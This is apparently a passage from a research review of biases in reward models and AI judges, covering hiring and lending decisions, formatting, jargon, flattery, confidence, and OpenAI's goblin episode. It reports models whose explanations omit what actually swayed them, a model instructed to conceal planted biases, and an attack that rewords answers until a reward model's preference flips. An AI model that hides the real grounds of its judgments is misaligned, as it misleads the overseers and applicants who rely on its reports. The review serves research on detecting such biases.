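Attributes that are not on the list of hiring biases may still affect decisions. In a separate check on Google's Gemma 3 12B, four attributes from the list raised acceptance by an average of 1.6 points, and five that had not been significant raised it by 2.0.

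### Spanish, grammar and a formal tone

Arcuschin and colleagues call only the three language findings new. Alibaba's QwQ-32B accepted applicants at a rate 4 percentage points higher when their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job didn't require. However, the rewriter sometimes also added translation work or bilingual teaching, which gave those applicants more experience.

To test whether the model was responding to language skills or to ethnicity, the researchers compared four languages on 200 résumés each. Spanish changed acceptance by +3.5 to +5.0 points, French by −0.5 to +2.0, German by −2.5 to +1.0 and Mandarin by 0 to +5.5. They read this as a sign that ethnicity or culture plays a part. But none of the effects survived the full search, and QwQ-32B wasn't among the four models in this comparison. Spanish is also the most widely spoken of these languages in the United States,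 so employers there may find it the most useful.

The preference for good English is more convincing as a fault, since grammar is a poor guide to whether somebody will repay a loan. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loan applications in flawless English than in versions full of errors. Good English had a much larger effect in hiring, 21.5 points, but the search discarded it because the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. The search also discarded a 20-point preference for candidates who live near the job. A search for hidden biases may therefore discard some of the strongest preferences.

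The evidence on formal tone, which swayed only the Gemma models, is harder to interpret because the two versions in the printed example differ in content as well as tone. The casual applicant wants $73,937 to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" holiday with family.

### Was there anything to mention?

Each version of an application received one randomly sampled answer, so some decisions would have changed even if the versions had been identical. In those cases the attribute had no influence, and the model's reasoning correctly omitted it.

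This matters for Claude's preference for minority religions. The published p-value implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, with a surplus of about 92 in favour of the minority. If all the other changes were random, a model that always disclosed religion's influence would have cited it in only about 26% of the changed cases, and the search would still have classed the bias as unmentioned. The actual rate was 12.4%, which suggests that Claude sometimes left out religion's influence. The evidence of omission is much stronger for Claude's preference for ethnic minorities in lending, where the surplus makes up more than half of the changes but the reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the changed cases. Sampling several answers to each version would show how many changes are random.

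Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the search on planted biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to always approve or reject applicants based on one attribute and to conceal this. The search found 34 of 40 such biases, and the mention check wrongly removed the other six. An instruction to always approve should have a far larger effect than 3 points, though, so this success rate is weak evidence of how well the search finds small biases. In five runs on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, without planted biases, the search found a preference for women every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice.

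A search can also find no hidden biases because a model's preferences appear openly in its answers. The search found none in the admissions decisions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but on one race-related attribute, the check flagged 67.5% of Grok's answers to unedited applications, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Some of Grok's answers counted an applicant's presumed ethnicity in the applicant's favour.

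### What judges leave out of their explanations

AI judges that compare answers also leave influences out of their explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented dates to pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when they swapped the labels. None of its explanations mentioned the dates.

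A follow-up with six judges, by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found the opposite mismatch as well. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the supposed ethnicity of the authors in 25% of its explanations, and Qwen3-235B did so in 46%. Yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved their choices by only 0 and 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs. (A mention isn't always a claim that the label mattered, so these explanations may not all be false.)

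A search that takes its candidates from a judge's explanations, as BiasScope does, can miss real preferences and propose others that don't affect the judge's decisions. The rewriting test that Lai and colleagues apply helps rule out the preferences that have no effect, but it doesn't help find the missed ones. o3 proposes attributes from the inputs alone, so its proposals don't depend on explanations. Using both sources would produce a wider range of candidates.

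A model's explanations of its decisions are still useful for forming hypotheses about how it decides, but they are poor proof. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how another model would decide a slightly altered version of a case, such as one with a patient of a different age. Seeing the other model's explanation of its original decision eliminated 11% to 37% of their errors, depending on which of 18 models had written it. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

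Newer judges have the same problem. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 a file of answers to grade. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written every answer, but the researchers randomly labelled each one as the work of one of four other models. Both graders favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 also chose answers labelled as Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and those labelled as GPT-4o 26% of the time. The researchers checked 500 reports from each grader and found no mention of using the labels, but they didn't examine the graders' private reasoning.

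One remedy is to have the judge record its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges write notes on each text, with quotations, and then score the texts from those notes without revising the notes. This made both verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to false labels. A simpler solution, when the irrelevant feature is a label, is to hide it from the judge. When Betley and colleagues told both graders to load only the questions and answers from the file, the preference disappeared. Grammar and tone are harder to remove from an answer, so a developer has to test for their influence by rewriting the text.

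## Which kinds of features recur: formatting, tone, confidence, phrasing and topic

Here are the main findings of the searches by kind of feature.

| Kind | Search | Scorer | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Wang and colleagues | Skywork's 8B reward model | For triple spaces in answers about politics | Strong: all three rewriters agree |
| Length and detail | Lai and colleagues | Seven small AI judges | For more detail and explanation | Moderate: large effects, but hard to separate from length |
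| Tone | Wedgwood and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude, Gemini | Against emotional or empathetic framing | Moderate: three judges agree, but no rewriting test |
| Confidence | He and colleagues | RM-Mistral | For assertive wording and stated percentages | Weak: 50 pairs and no average effect |
| Phrasing | Christian and colleagues | Ten reward models | Against names of groups of people, for common words | Moderate to weak: mostly one-word answers |
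| Topic | Wang and colleagues | Skywork's 8B reward model | Triple spaces gain 2.37 on conspiracy theories and lose 3.68 on workplace emails | Strong: large effects on 240 pairs per topic |

Each row comes from one group of researchers, and few of the searches used the same scorer. Studies that chose their features in advance partly make up for this, because they tested the same feature on several scorers.

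### Bold type, lists and emoji

Wang and colleagues tested their rewriting method on seven formatting features before searching for new ones. Most came from *From Lists to Emojis* by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who collected 200 answers with each feature, removed the feature from each answer, and measured how often seven scorers preferred the original.

The table shows the Skywork model's bias strengths alongside results from two of those scorers: the reward model FsfairX, and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model acting as a judge. The bias strengths have margins of ±0.08 to ±0.28. A win rate of 50% means no preference.

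| Feature | Skywork, broad prompts | Skywork, how-to prompts | FsfairX win rate | GPT-4 Turbo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +0.39 | +1.04 | 95.5% | 89.5% |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 | 68.5% | 75.8% |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 | not tested | not tested |
| Opening such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 | 64.5% | 87.3% |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 | 28.5% | 80.5% |
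| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 | 15.0% | 86.8% |

Bold type is the most consistent preference. Six of the seven scorers in the older study favoured it, and so did the Skywork model on both sets of prompts. The scorers differ most on emoji. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured them, but they lowered the Skywork model's score by 2.20, which means it would choose the version with emoji only about 10% of the time. A chatbot's use of emoji could therefore depend on which scorer is used to train it.

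Wang and colleagues call their results roughly consistent with those for FsfairX. The results agree on bold type, exclamation marks and emoji, but not on links or openings such as "Sure", which FsfairX mildly favoured and the Skywork model penalised on broad prompts.

The results for lists may differ partly because the two studies made opposite edits. Zhang and colleagues removed lists that a chatbot had written, presumably in answers whose content suited a list. Wang and colleagues added lists to answers, including many that probably worked better as prose. The same scorer could give lower scores after both kinds of edit.

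Comparing natural answers can suggest that a reward model favours a feature when it actually penalises it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) divided the pairs in RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or fewer exclamation marks than the worse one. FsfairX picked the better answer 90.8% of the time when it had more, but 71.1% when it had fewer. However, when Zhang and colleagues removed exclamation marks from answers, FsfairX usually preferred the edited versions. Answers with more exclamation marks may also be longer or friendlier, or the pairs where the better answer has fewer may be harder. A reward model with 70 billion parameters also did worse on those pairs, at 90.7% against 97.9%.

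A reward model can learn a formatting bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues deleted every training pair that contained bold type or lists, then added a few pairs in which only the better answer had the feature. When these made up 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs at most, the reward model's win rate for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more bold type and lists than before, as did one trained with the cleaned reward model.

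Training against some biases doesn't protect a model from others. Another group retrained FsfairX to resist several known biases, but not formatting bias. The retrained model's win rate for bold type fell to 77.5%, but for lists it rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Newer reward models are less easily swayed by style, although the improvement varies within a single series. RM-Bench has an easy condition, in which the right answer has the more attractive style, and a hard one, in which the wrong answer does. According to scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the gap in accuracy between the two conditions is 10.5 points for the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched, compared with 46.8 points for a much larger Skywork model from the previous series. But the gap is 33.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues studied, which belongs to the new series. A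 search of that smaller model might well find more formatting biases than Wang and colleagues found in their larger one.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, lists, flattery, jargon and vagueness. Their example of jargon is the claim that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", meaning that it helps maintain healthy blood pressure. They used the double-rewrite method from *RATE*. For each feature, they asked people to compare 100 pairs of responses, with three votes per pair. They then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

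The reward models chose differently from most people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, which is worse than chance. For lists, they differed on only about 15% of pairs because people liked the lists too, so a preference for lists on these questions is hard to call a bias. Flattery was mainly a problem for the AI judges, which chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

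Several searches also point to a preference for formal language. Lai and colleagues found one in their smallest judge, He and colleagues in RM-Mistral, Wedgwood and colleagues in GPT-5.1, and Arcuschin and colleagues in two Gemma models. None of these findings is convincing alone, but they are stronger evidence together because four different methods agree. By contrast, the Skywork model's apparent preference for psychology vocabulary almost disappeared when two other rewriters made the edits.

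The preference for vagueness may only appear to contradict the preferences for detail and concreteness that Lai and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues found, because the vague answers in this test make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The printed example lists four benefits of exercise and explains none of them. Scorers may be rewarding the number of points covered, which would fit RM-Mistral's preference for answers that broaden the scope. The vagueness questions were also all about research on language processing, where scorers may struggle to check specific claims. Making each claim less specific without changing the number of claims would separate the effect of vagueness from that of breadth.

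Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. The trained reward models preferred jargon much more strongly than people did.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on pairs in which a rewriter had added one of the features to the worse answer. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the retraining made them favour both too little. Checking whether people share a bias before training it out would help avoid this problem.

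### Rewarding an answer for sounding sure

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the new Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023. Wang and colleagues searched one of these Skywork models, called Skywork-Llama below because of its base model.

Their tests give much better evidence on confidence than the handful of pairs behind the RM-Mistral finding. Given the same wrong answer with and without a warning of uncertainty, Skywork-Llama preferred the version with the warning only 0.7% to 10% of the time, depending on the question set. The Allen Institute's model was an exception on one set, where it preferred the version with the warning 62.6% of the time.

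The researchers also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a reward model would favour "high" on questions it can answer and "low" on the rest. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's own correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama, the highest of the five, and about zero for the oldest model. Skywork-Llama therefore favours confidence to some extent when it is justified, even though it almost always gives a lower reward to answers that include a warning in words.

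### What a linear correction could remove

Fein and colleagues tried to remove several biases without retraining. Call the list of numbers in a reward model's final internal state h. They averaged h over answers with a feature, subtracted the average over matching answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, and the correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

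corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

When α is 1, the corrected state has no component along p. In a made-up example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then p · h is 2 and the corrected state is (0.8, −0.6).

The table shows how this affected Skywork-Llama. The last two rows use questions from BigBench, and the row on option order uses school mathematics.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the right answer carries a warning | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |
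| Accuracy lost when somebody pads the right answer | 7.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Accuracy gap between listing the right option first and last | 24.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Accepts a user's wrong suggestion on a question it can answer | 30.5% | 17.7% |
| Accepts a user's right suggestion on a question it gets wrong | 35.9% | 16.0% |

The correction almost eliminated the penalty for uncertainty, but it also made Skywork-Llama less likely to prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one. On questions the model got right, it chose the plain answer at least 93% of the time before the correction and only 59% to 74% of the time afterwards. Applying the full correction to the confidence labels also cut the useful correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although applying half the correction left it intact.

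The four newer reward models all became less accurate when a language model padded the correct answer, which is the reverse of the familiar bias toward length. The older model did no better than guessing when it compared short correct answers with wrong ones, but it picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time once that answer was padded. The newer models' developers had trained them to avoid rewarding length, and Fein and colleagues think this training went too far. The correction cut the Allen Institute model's accuracy loss from 25 points to about 6, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama was too small to be significant.

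Fein and colleagues tested the effect of option order by moving the correct option within the question's list of choices, because a reward model scores one answer at a time and can't favour whichever answer comes first. The older model favoured the last option, and the newer ones favoured the first. In multiple-choice questions, the correction reduced the effect of position for three of the five models, but not for Skywork-Llama.

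The correction did not work well for agreement with the user. Skywork-Llama accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but its acceptance of right ones fell even more. Both kinds of agreement seem to involve the same part of the model's internal state, so removing one removes the other.

The least familiar of these findings is that reward models prefer the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each of ten language models was to write the answer, compared with the other nine, and correlated this figure with the reward. All five reward models gave higher rewards to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Skywork-Llama also favoured the style of its own base model (0.19) and disfavoured that of two older Llama models (−0.18 and −0.21). The average correlation, ignoring the sign, was only about 0.1.

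These correlations don't separate style from quality. Answers that resemble an older chatbot's may get lower rewards because they are worse, and nobody rewrote an answer from one model's style into another's to test this.

Fein and colleagues say that a simple linear correction can't fix model style, but they don't report rewards before and after trying one. In a separate test, they removed one direction from the reward models' internal states and checked whether a simple classifier could still detect the style. For four of the five models, the classifier then did little better than guessing, much as it did for uncertainty, which suggests that a linear correction might work.

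### Goblins in ChatGPT

Researchers found all the biases above by examining a scorer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias that people first noticed in a chatbot.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. This didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

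Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers, but those answers contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest on average. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. When the company compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the signal tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

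The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. Creature words increased in them by nearly the same proportion during training, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with those instructions. Examples used to train GPT-5.5 also contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep creature words out of its answers.

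OpenAI's comparison doesn't prove that the reward signal favoured the word "goblin" itself, because the signal was supposed to reward playfulness and playful answers are more likely to mention goblins. Replacing "goblin" with an equally playful word in the same answers would separate the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness. The 76.2% figure also counts datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Still, the concentration of goblin mentions in one personality makes the general explanation convincing.

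An automated search could have missed this bias even if OpenAI had run one before training. Wang and colleagues keep a feature only if their reference judge prefers answers without it, which is why they discarded "Hope this helps!" A single mention of a goblin is harmless and possibly charming, so a judge comparing two answers might not mark it down. The mentions become a fault only when they recur across thousands of conversations, which no comparison of two answers can reveal. Searching for features that a scorer rewards and a judge neither favours nor penalises would help, but it would also produce many more candidates to check.

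### The same model on different subjects

The effect of triple spaces reverses between topics, while the formatting scores mostly change in size. The score for lists is 2.28 points higher for how-to guides than for broad prompts. The penalty for links mostly disappears in how-to guides, but emoji are still penalized.

Biases that have nothing to do with formatting also depend on the subject. The results from Fein and colleagues for Skywork-Llama vary widely across four sets of questions:

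| Test | School mathematics | MMLU (57 academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (factual questions) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a wrong answer with a warning to the same answer without one | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Accepts a user's wrong suggestion on a question it can answer | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy gap between listing the right option first and last | 24.3 points | 1.8 points | 3.1 points | 0.0 points |

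Mathematics has the worst figure in every row. The answers in these tests give only a final result, so the reward model has to solve the problem itself or rely on other clues, such as the user's suggestion or the order of the options. If that is the reason, the biases should shrink when the answers show their working, which would be easy to test.

### How much of this is new?

A large share of these findings involve length, detail or flattery, although researchers describe many of the findings as new. The following count is rough because some findings fit more than one category. Praise for vigilance and encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory count as flattery, and unsourced quotations count as detail.

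| Search | Findings counted | Length, detail or flattery | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Skywork | 10 | 6 | Triple spaces, claim to keep learning, claim to be objective, mental health suggestion |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 13 | 9 | Formatting, arithmetic errors, stereotypes, moral licensing |
| He and colleagues, RM-Mistral | 6 | 3 | Polished style, assertive wording, precise uncertainty |
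| Wedgwood and colleagues, general answers | 2 | 1 | Dislike of emotional framing |

That makes 19 of 31, or about three-fifths. The share would be higher without moral licensing and stereotypes, which raised Qwen3-8B's error rate by less than a percentage point.

A finding can be useful even if its description is familiar. A developer who knows only that a reward model favours detail would not know that it also favours refusals that explain how people get caught. The narrower finding identifies a situation in which the general preference does harm. But a developer who treats the 19 as separate faults, and writes training data for each, may be correcting the same preference repeatedly.

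Thesearches most consistently found a bias toward detail. The Skywork model rewarded invented details, Qwen3-8B made more mistakes when wrong answers were more elaborate, and GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini all favoured concrete answers more than people did. These scorers range from small open models to large commercial ones, and the searches used three different methods.

The scorers differ most on caution. Qwen3-8B tended to prefer practical advice to cautious guidance, whereas Claude and GPT-5.1 favoured refusals of harmful requests more than people did. The Skywork model rewarded both a suggestion to see a mental health professional and tips about getting caught. Each developer makes its own choices about safety training, so there is little reason to expect all scorers to treat caution the same way.

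Scorers also differ in how they treat length. The small judges that Lai and colleagues tested chose wrong answers more often when a rewriter lengthened them, while the newer reward models in the mathematics test penalised padding in correct answers. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a scorer favours long answers, and researchers may misread the results of a search that controls for length in only one direction. In the single-token search by Christian and colleagues, every answer has the same length, so a preference for length can't explain its findings about common words and the names of groups.

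## How large the effects are and how well they hold up

The searches measure effects in points of reward, win rates, error rates and changes in acceptance. Only some of these measures can be converted to a common scale, the percentage of the time a scorer prefers the version with the feature, so the biases can't all be ranked by size.

### From reward gaps to percentages

Bold type earned 0.39 points on broad prompts in the search by Wang and colleagues, which corresponds to a 60% preference under the Bradley–Terry rule. The roughly 1.2 points for triple spaces in answers about politics correspond to a 77% preference, and the 2.52 points for invented details to 93%.

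A reward model gives the same answer the same reward every time, so when two versions of an answer are compared repeatedly, the same one always scores higher. The percentage is the model's implied prediction of how often people would prefer the higher-scoring version.

The forecast also applies only to a pair with exactly that gap. Suppose a feature raises the reward by 6 in one pair and lowers it by 2 in another. The average gap is 2, which converts to a probability of 88%. But the two pairs convert to 99.8% and 12%, which average 56%. This average is lower because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a gain of 6 raises it little more than a moderate gain would.

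The published margins of error allow a rough estimate of how much the gaps vary between pairs. For triple spaces, a 95% margin of ±0.29 on about 250 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 2.3, almost twice the average effect. The table's figures are based on the approximation that the gaps follow a bell curve. They come from Claude Haiku's edits, except for invented details, which Wang and colleagues tested separately.

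| Attribute added | Average gap | Preference at that gap | Estimated average preference | Estimated share of pairs where the reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health suggestion | 3.20 | 96% | 83% | 88% |
| Invented details | 2.52 | 93% | 71% | 73% |
| Explanations in brackets | 1.47 | 81% | 74% | 84% |
| Claim to be objective | 1.33 | 79% | 67% | 71% |
| Unsourced quotation | 1.24 | 78% | 61% | 62% |
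| Triple spaces, politics | 1.20 | 77% | 66% | 70% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | 0.95 | 72% | 65% | 71% |

By these estimates, the 93% figure for invented details overstates the typical preference by about 20 percentage points, and invented details lower the reward in roughly a quarter of pairs. The explanations in brackets raise the reward by much less on average, but they do so more reliably.

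### Units that don't convert

Raw rewards from two reward models aren't comparable. A developer could multiply every reward by ten without changing any rankings. Training can also stretch the scale, since a model that already ranks its training pairs correctly can lower its training loss further by widening all the gaps between their rewards. So the 0.72 points that RM-Mistral added for restating an equation might be a larger or smaller effect than 1.2 points from Skywork's model.

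*RATE* standardises the average gap by dividing it by a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If rewards typically vary by 6 points, a gap of 1.2 is a standardised effect of 0.2, but if they vary by 1.5, a gap of only 0.6 is an effect of 0.4. Searches could easily report the standardised effect next to the raw gap.

Lai and colleagues measure the rise in AI judges' error rate, which depends on how close the judge's decisions were to begin with. If a bias adds 1 point to the wrong answer's score, the error rate doesn't change when the right answer leads by 3 points in every pair, but it goes from 0% to 100% when the lead is half a point in every pair. The 10.1-point rise in Qwen3-8B's error rate from elaboration therefore can't be compared with a 77% preference for triple spaces. It measures how often the added detail changed the verdict, which is what someone using the judge wants to know,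 but it doesn't measure the strength of the underlying preference.

AI judges can be put on the percentage scale if they compare two versions of the same answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with answers in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. With ties counted as half, the published scores convert to these preferences for markdown:

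| Judge | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 55% |

Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same 30 pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The highest rate is clearly above the human average, but the lowest is only about five pairs above it.

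The way a test is built can also hide a bias. Soumik found almost no preference for the first or second answer, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues found that moving an answer to second place made Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose it 22 points more often. The two studies used different models, but their tests also differed. Soumik's position test used two identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could call them a tie. Position probably matters most when two answers are different but about equally good.

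### Rewriting an answer twice

The size of an effect also depends on what the rewriter changed, and the double rewrite from *RATE* is the best-developed correction for unwanted edits. In the paper's typing-error experiment, which includes a review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", the effect of starting with a vowel should be zero.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
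|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, an apparent penalty for vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct because neither rewrite has typing errors.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit. Correcting spelling satisfies this, but changes in length often don't, so rewriting twice can't show whether the Skywork model rewards a mental health suggestion or just a longer refusal. The second is that the side effects add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. This would fail if, say, spelling affected the reward only in formal answers.

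None of the automated searches uses the full method, although Bharadwaj et al. used it for their fixed list of features. Arcuschin et al. and He et al. come closest, because they edit texts in both directions.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, so cost is a poor reason to leave this step out, although longer answers would cost more to rewrite.

The correction can substantially change the conclusions. On several leading reward models, *RATE* found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did, and it suggests that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. It also distinguishes the effect of adding a feature to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it, since the two need not match. All the bias strengths in the Skywork search are for adding a feature, so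 they don't measure how much reward a chatbot would lose by dropping a habit it already has.

### Language models check language models

In most of the searches, language models propose the features, rewrite the answers and decide whether the result is worse. If these models share a blind spot, a wrong conclusion can get through every stage.

The Skywork search has more checks than the others, but models perform most of these too. In one, a language model looked at original and edited answers and guessed which attribute the rewriter had added. Another model then scored how closely each guess matched the actual attribute, and gave 93% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. This is good evidence that the edits are recognisable, but it doesn't rule out other differences that people would notice.

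A reward can change a lot without a change in any feature that a person could name. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of an answer that the reward was most sensitive to, keeping the meaning, until the reward model's preference flipped. This was a deliberate attack, and an ordinary rewriter would rarely produce such wording by accident.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect when they swapped the answer formats of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The right solutions lost a lot of reward and the wrong ones gained. A search could measure how much harmless edits of this kind move the reward, and count a named feature as a bias only if it moves the reward more than they do.

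Few of the human checks address the main question of whether the feature makes an answer worse. The four researchers who checked the pairs in JudgeBench-Pro agreed closely (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure seems to measure agreement on whether two answers reached the same result. Arcuschin and colleagues used two annotators to check whether explanations mentioned an attribute. Wang and colleagues checked their own candidates by hand. Outside readers don't seem to have compared the edited answers with the originals in any of the searches.

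Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes on each of 100 pairs per bias. Doing the same for the ten confirmed Skywork biases would take 3,000 votes, a small number compared with the millions of preferences used to train models.

### The findings ranked by evidence

The table ranks the main findings by how well they are supported, not by size or importance. The order is a judgement, since no finding is strong in every column.

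| | Finding | Tested on fresh data | Rewriters | Scorers | Length ruled out | Repeated by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward models favour confident wording over hedged wording | Yes | Fixed wording | Six reward models | Partly | Yes |
| 2 | Models favour women and minority applicants | No, but strict thresholds | One | Up to five of seven models | Partly | Yes |
| 3 | Skywork's model favours triple spaces on politics | Yes | Three | One | Yes | No |
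| 4 | Skywork's model favours invented evidence | Yes | Three for the quotation | One | No | No |
| 5 | AI judges favour more detail | Yes | Mostly one | Seven small judges | No | Partly |
| 6 | AI judges favour concrete answers over emotional ones | No | None | Three judges | Yes | No |
| 7 | Reward models give low scores to names of groups | Every token scored | None needed | Ten reward models | Yes | No |
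| 8 | RM-Mistral favours padding and stated percentages | No | One | One | No | Partly |
| 9 | Qwen3-8B is swayed by moral licensing | Yes | One | One | No | No |

The confidence finding ranks where it does mainly because Fein et al. tested a fixed phrase on five reward models. A search by He et al. found a bias involving assertive wording in a sixth, but that evidence alone would put the finding near the bottom of the ranking. The hiring results similarly rank where they do mainly because they match earlier results from Karvonen and Marks.

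The best-supported findings are the least new. This is partly unavoidable, because an unexpected bias has no earlier literature to support it. The finding on triple spaces ranks third, even though it comes from one reward model, because the three rewriters agree closely and the edit adds no words. The finding on group names covers ten reward models and controls length perfectly, but it ranks low because one-word answers are very unlike the text these models normally score.

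### Who has repeated the tests?

Nobody seems to have repeated the triple-space test on another reward model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) runs a similar test that adds extra spaces around punctuation, but it adds them to the prompt, not the answer, to imitate how users type.

This test would be very cheap to repeat, because replacing each space with three takes one line of code and requires neither a rewriter nor a reference judge. Wang and colleagues say they searched only one family of reward models because of the price of calls to the judge, but that price matters much less for retesting a bias than for finding one.

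They also call for tests on generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a score. Such a model might notice the odd spacing and penalize it, or ignore it. Neither such a test nor a replication of the Skywork findings on current frontier judges seems to have been published.

Outside researchers have studied RM-Mistral more. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested it on pairs where human preference and style conflict. It agreed with people on only 20.3% of these pairs, far worse than guessing, while the best of the five reward models agreed on 50.7%. After they reduced its dependence on features such as length and confidence, agreement rose to 56.1%. This supports the general view that style sways RM-Mistral, but not the specific list of six behaviours from He and colleagues.

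### Would training ever reach triple spaces?

The obvious objection to worrying about triple spaces is that chatbots don't write with them, so training has nothing to reinforce.

A formula makes the objection more precise. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, and a number λ sets the strength of this penalty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this setup to work out how a shift in reward changes the answers of an ideally trained chatbot. For two answers that differ only in a feature worth Δr points of reward, the result is:

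new odds = old odds × e^(Δr/λ)

The claim to "continuously learn" appeared in 10.2% of the sampled answers about AI consciousness, which is odds of 0.114. The average gap with Claude Haiku's and Grok's edits was 0.76. If λ is 0.5, the odds would grow by a factor of e^(0.76/0.5), or about 4.6, to 0.52, and the claim would appear in 34% of answers.

The table does the same for the seven Skywork biases that held up with all three rewriters. The last column is only an illustration, because the value of λ is made up and the calculation assumes that the gap is the same in every answer.

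| Attribute | Share of sampled answers | Average gap, two rewriters | Share after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for vigilance | 33.1% | 0.72 | 68% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | 10.2% | 0.76 | 34% |
| Mental health suggestion | 6.0% | 2.83 | 95% |
| Explanations in brackets | 5.5% | 1.51 | 54% |
| Unsourced quotation | 1.6% | 1.17 | 14% |
| Claim to be objective | 0.4% | 1.33 | 5% |
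| Triple spaces | 0.0% | 1.10 | close to 0% |

By this measure, a developer should worry much more about the mental health suggestion and the praise for vigilance than about the triple spaces. The size of the bias alone is a poor guide, because the claim to be objective has almost twice the gap of the praise for vigilance but starts from a far lower base.

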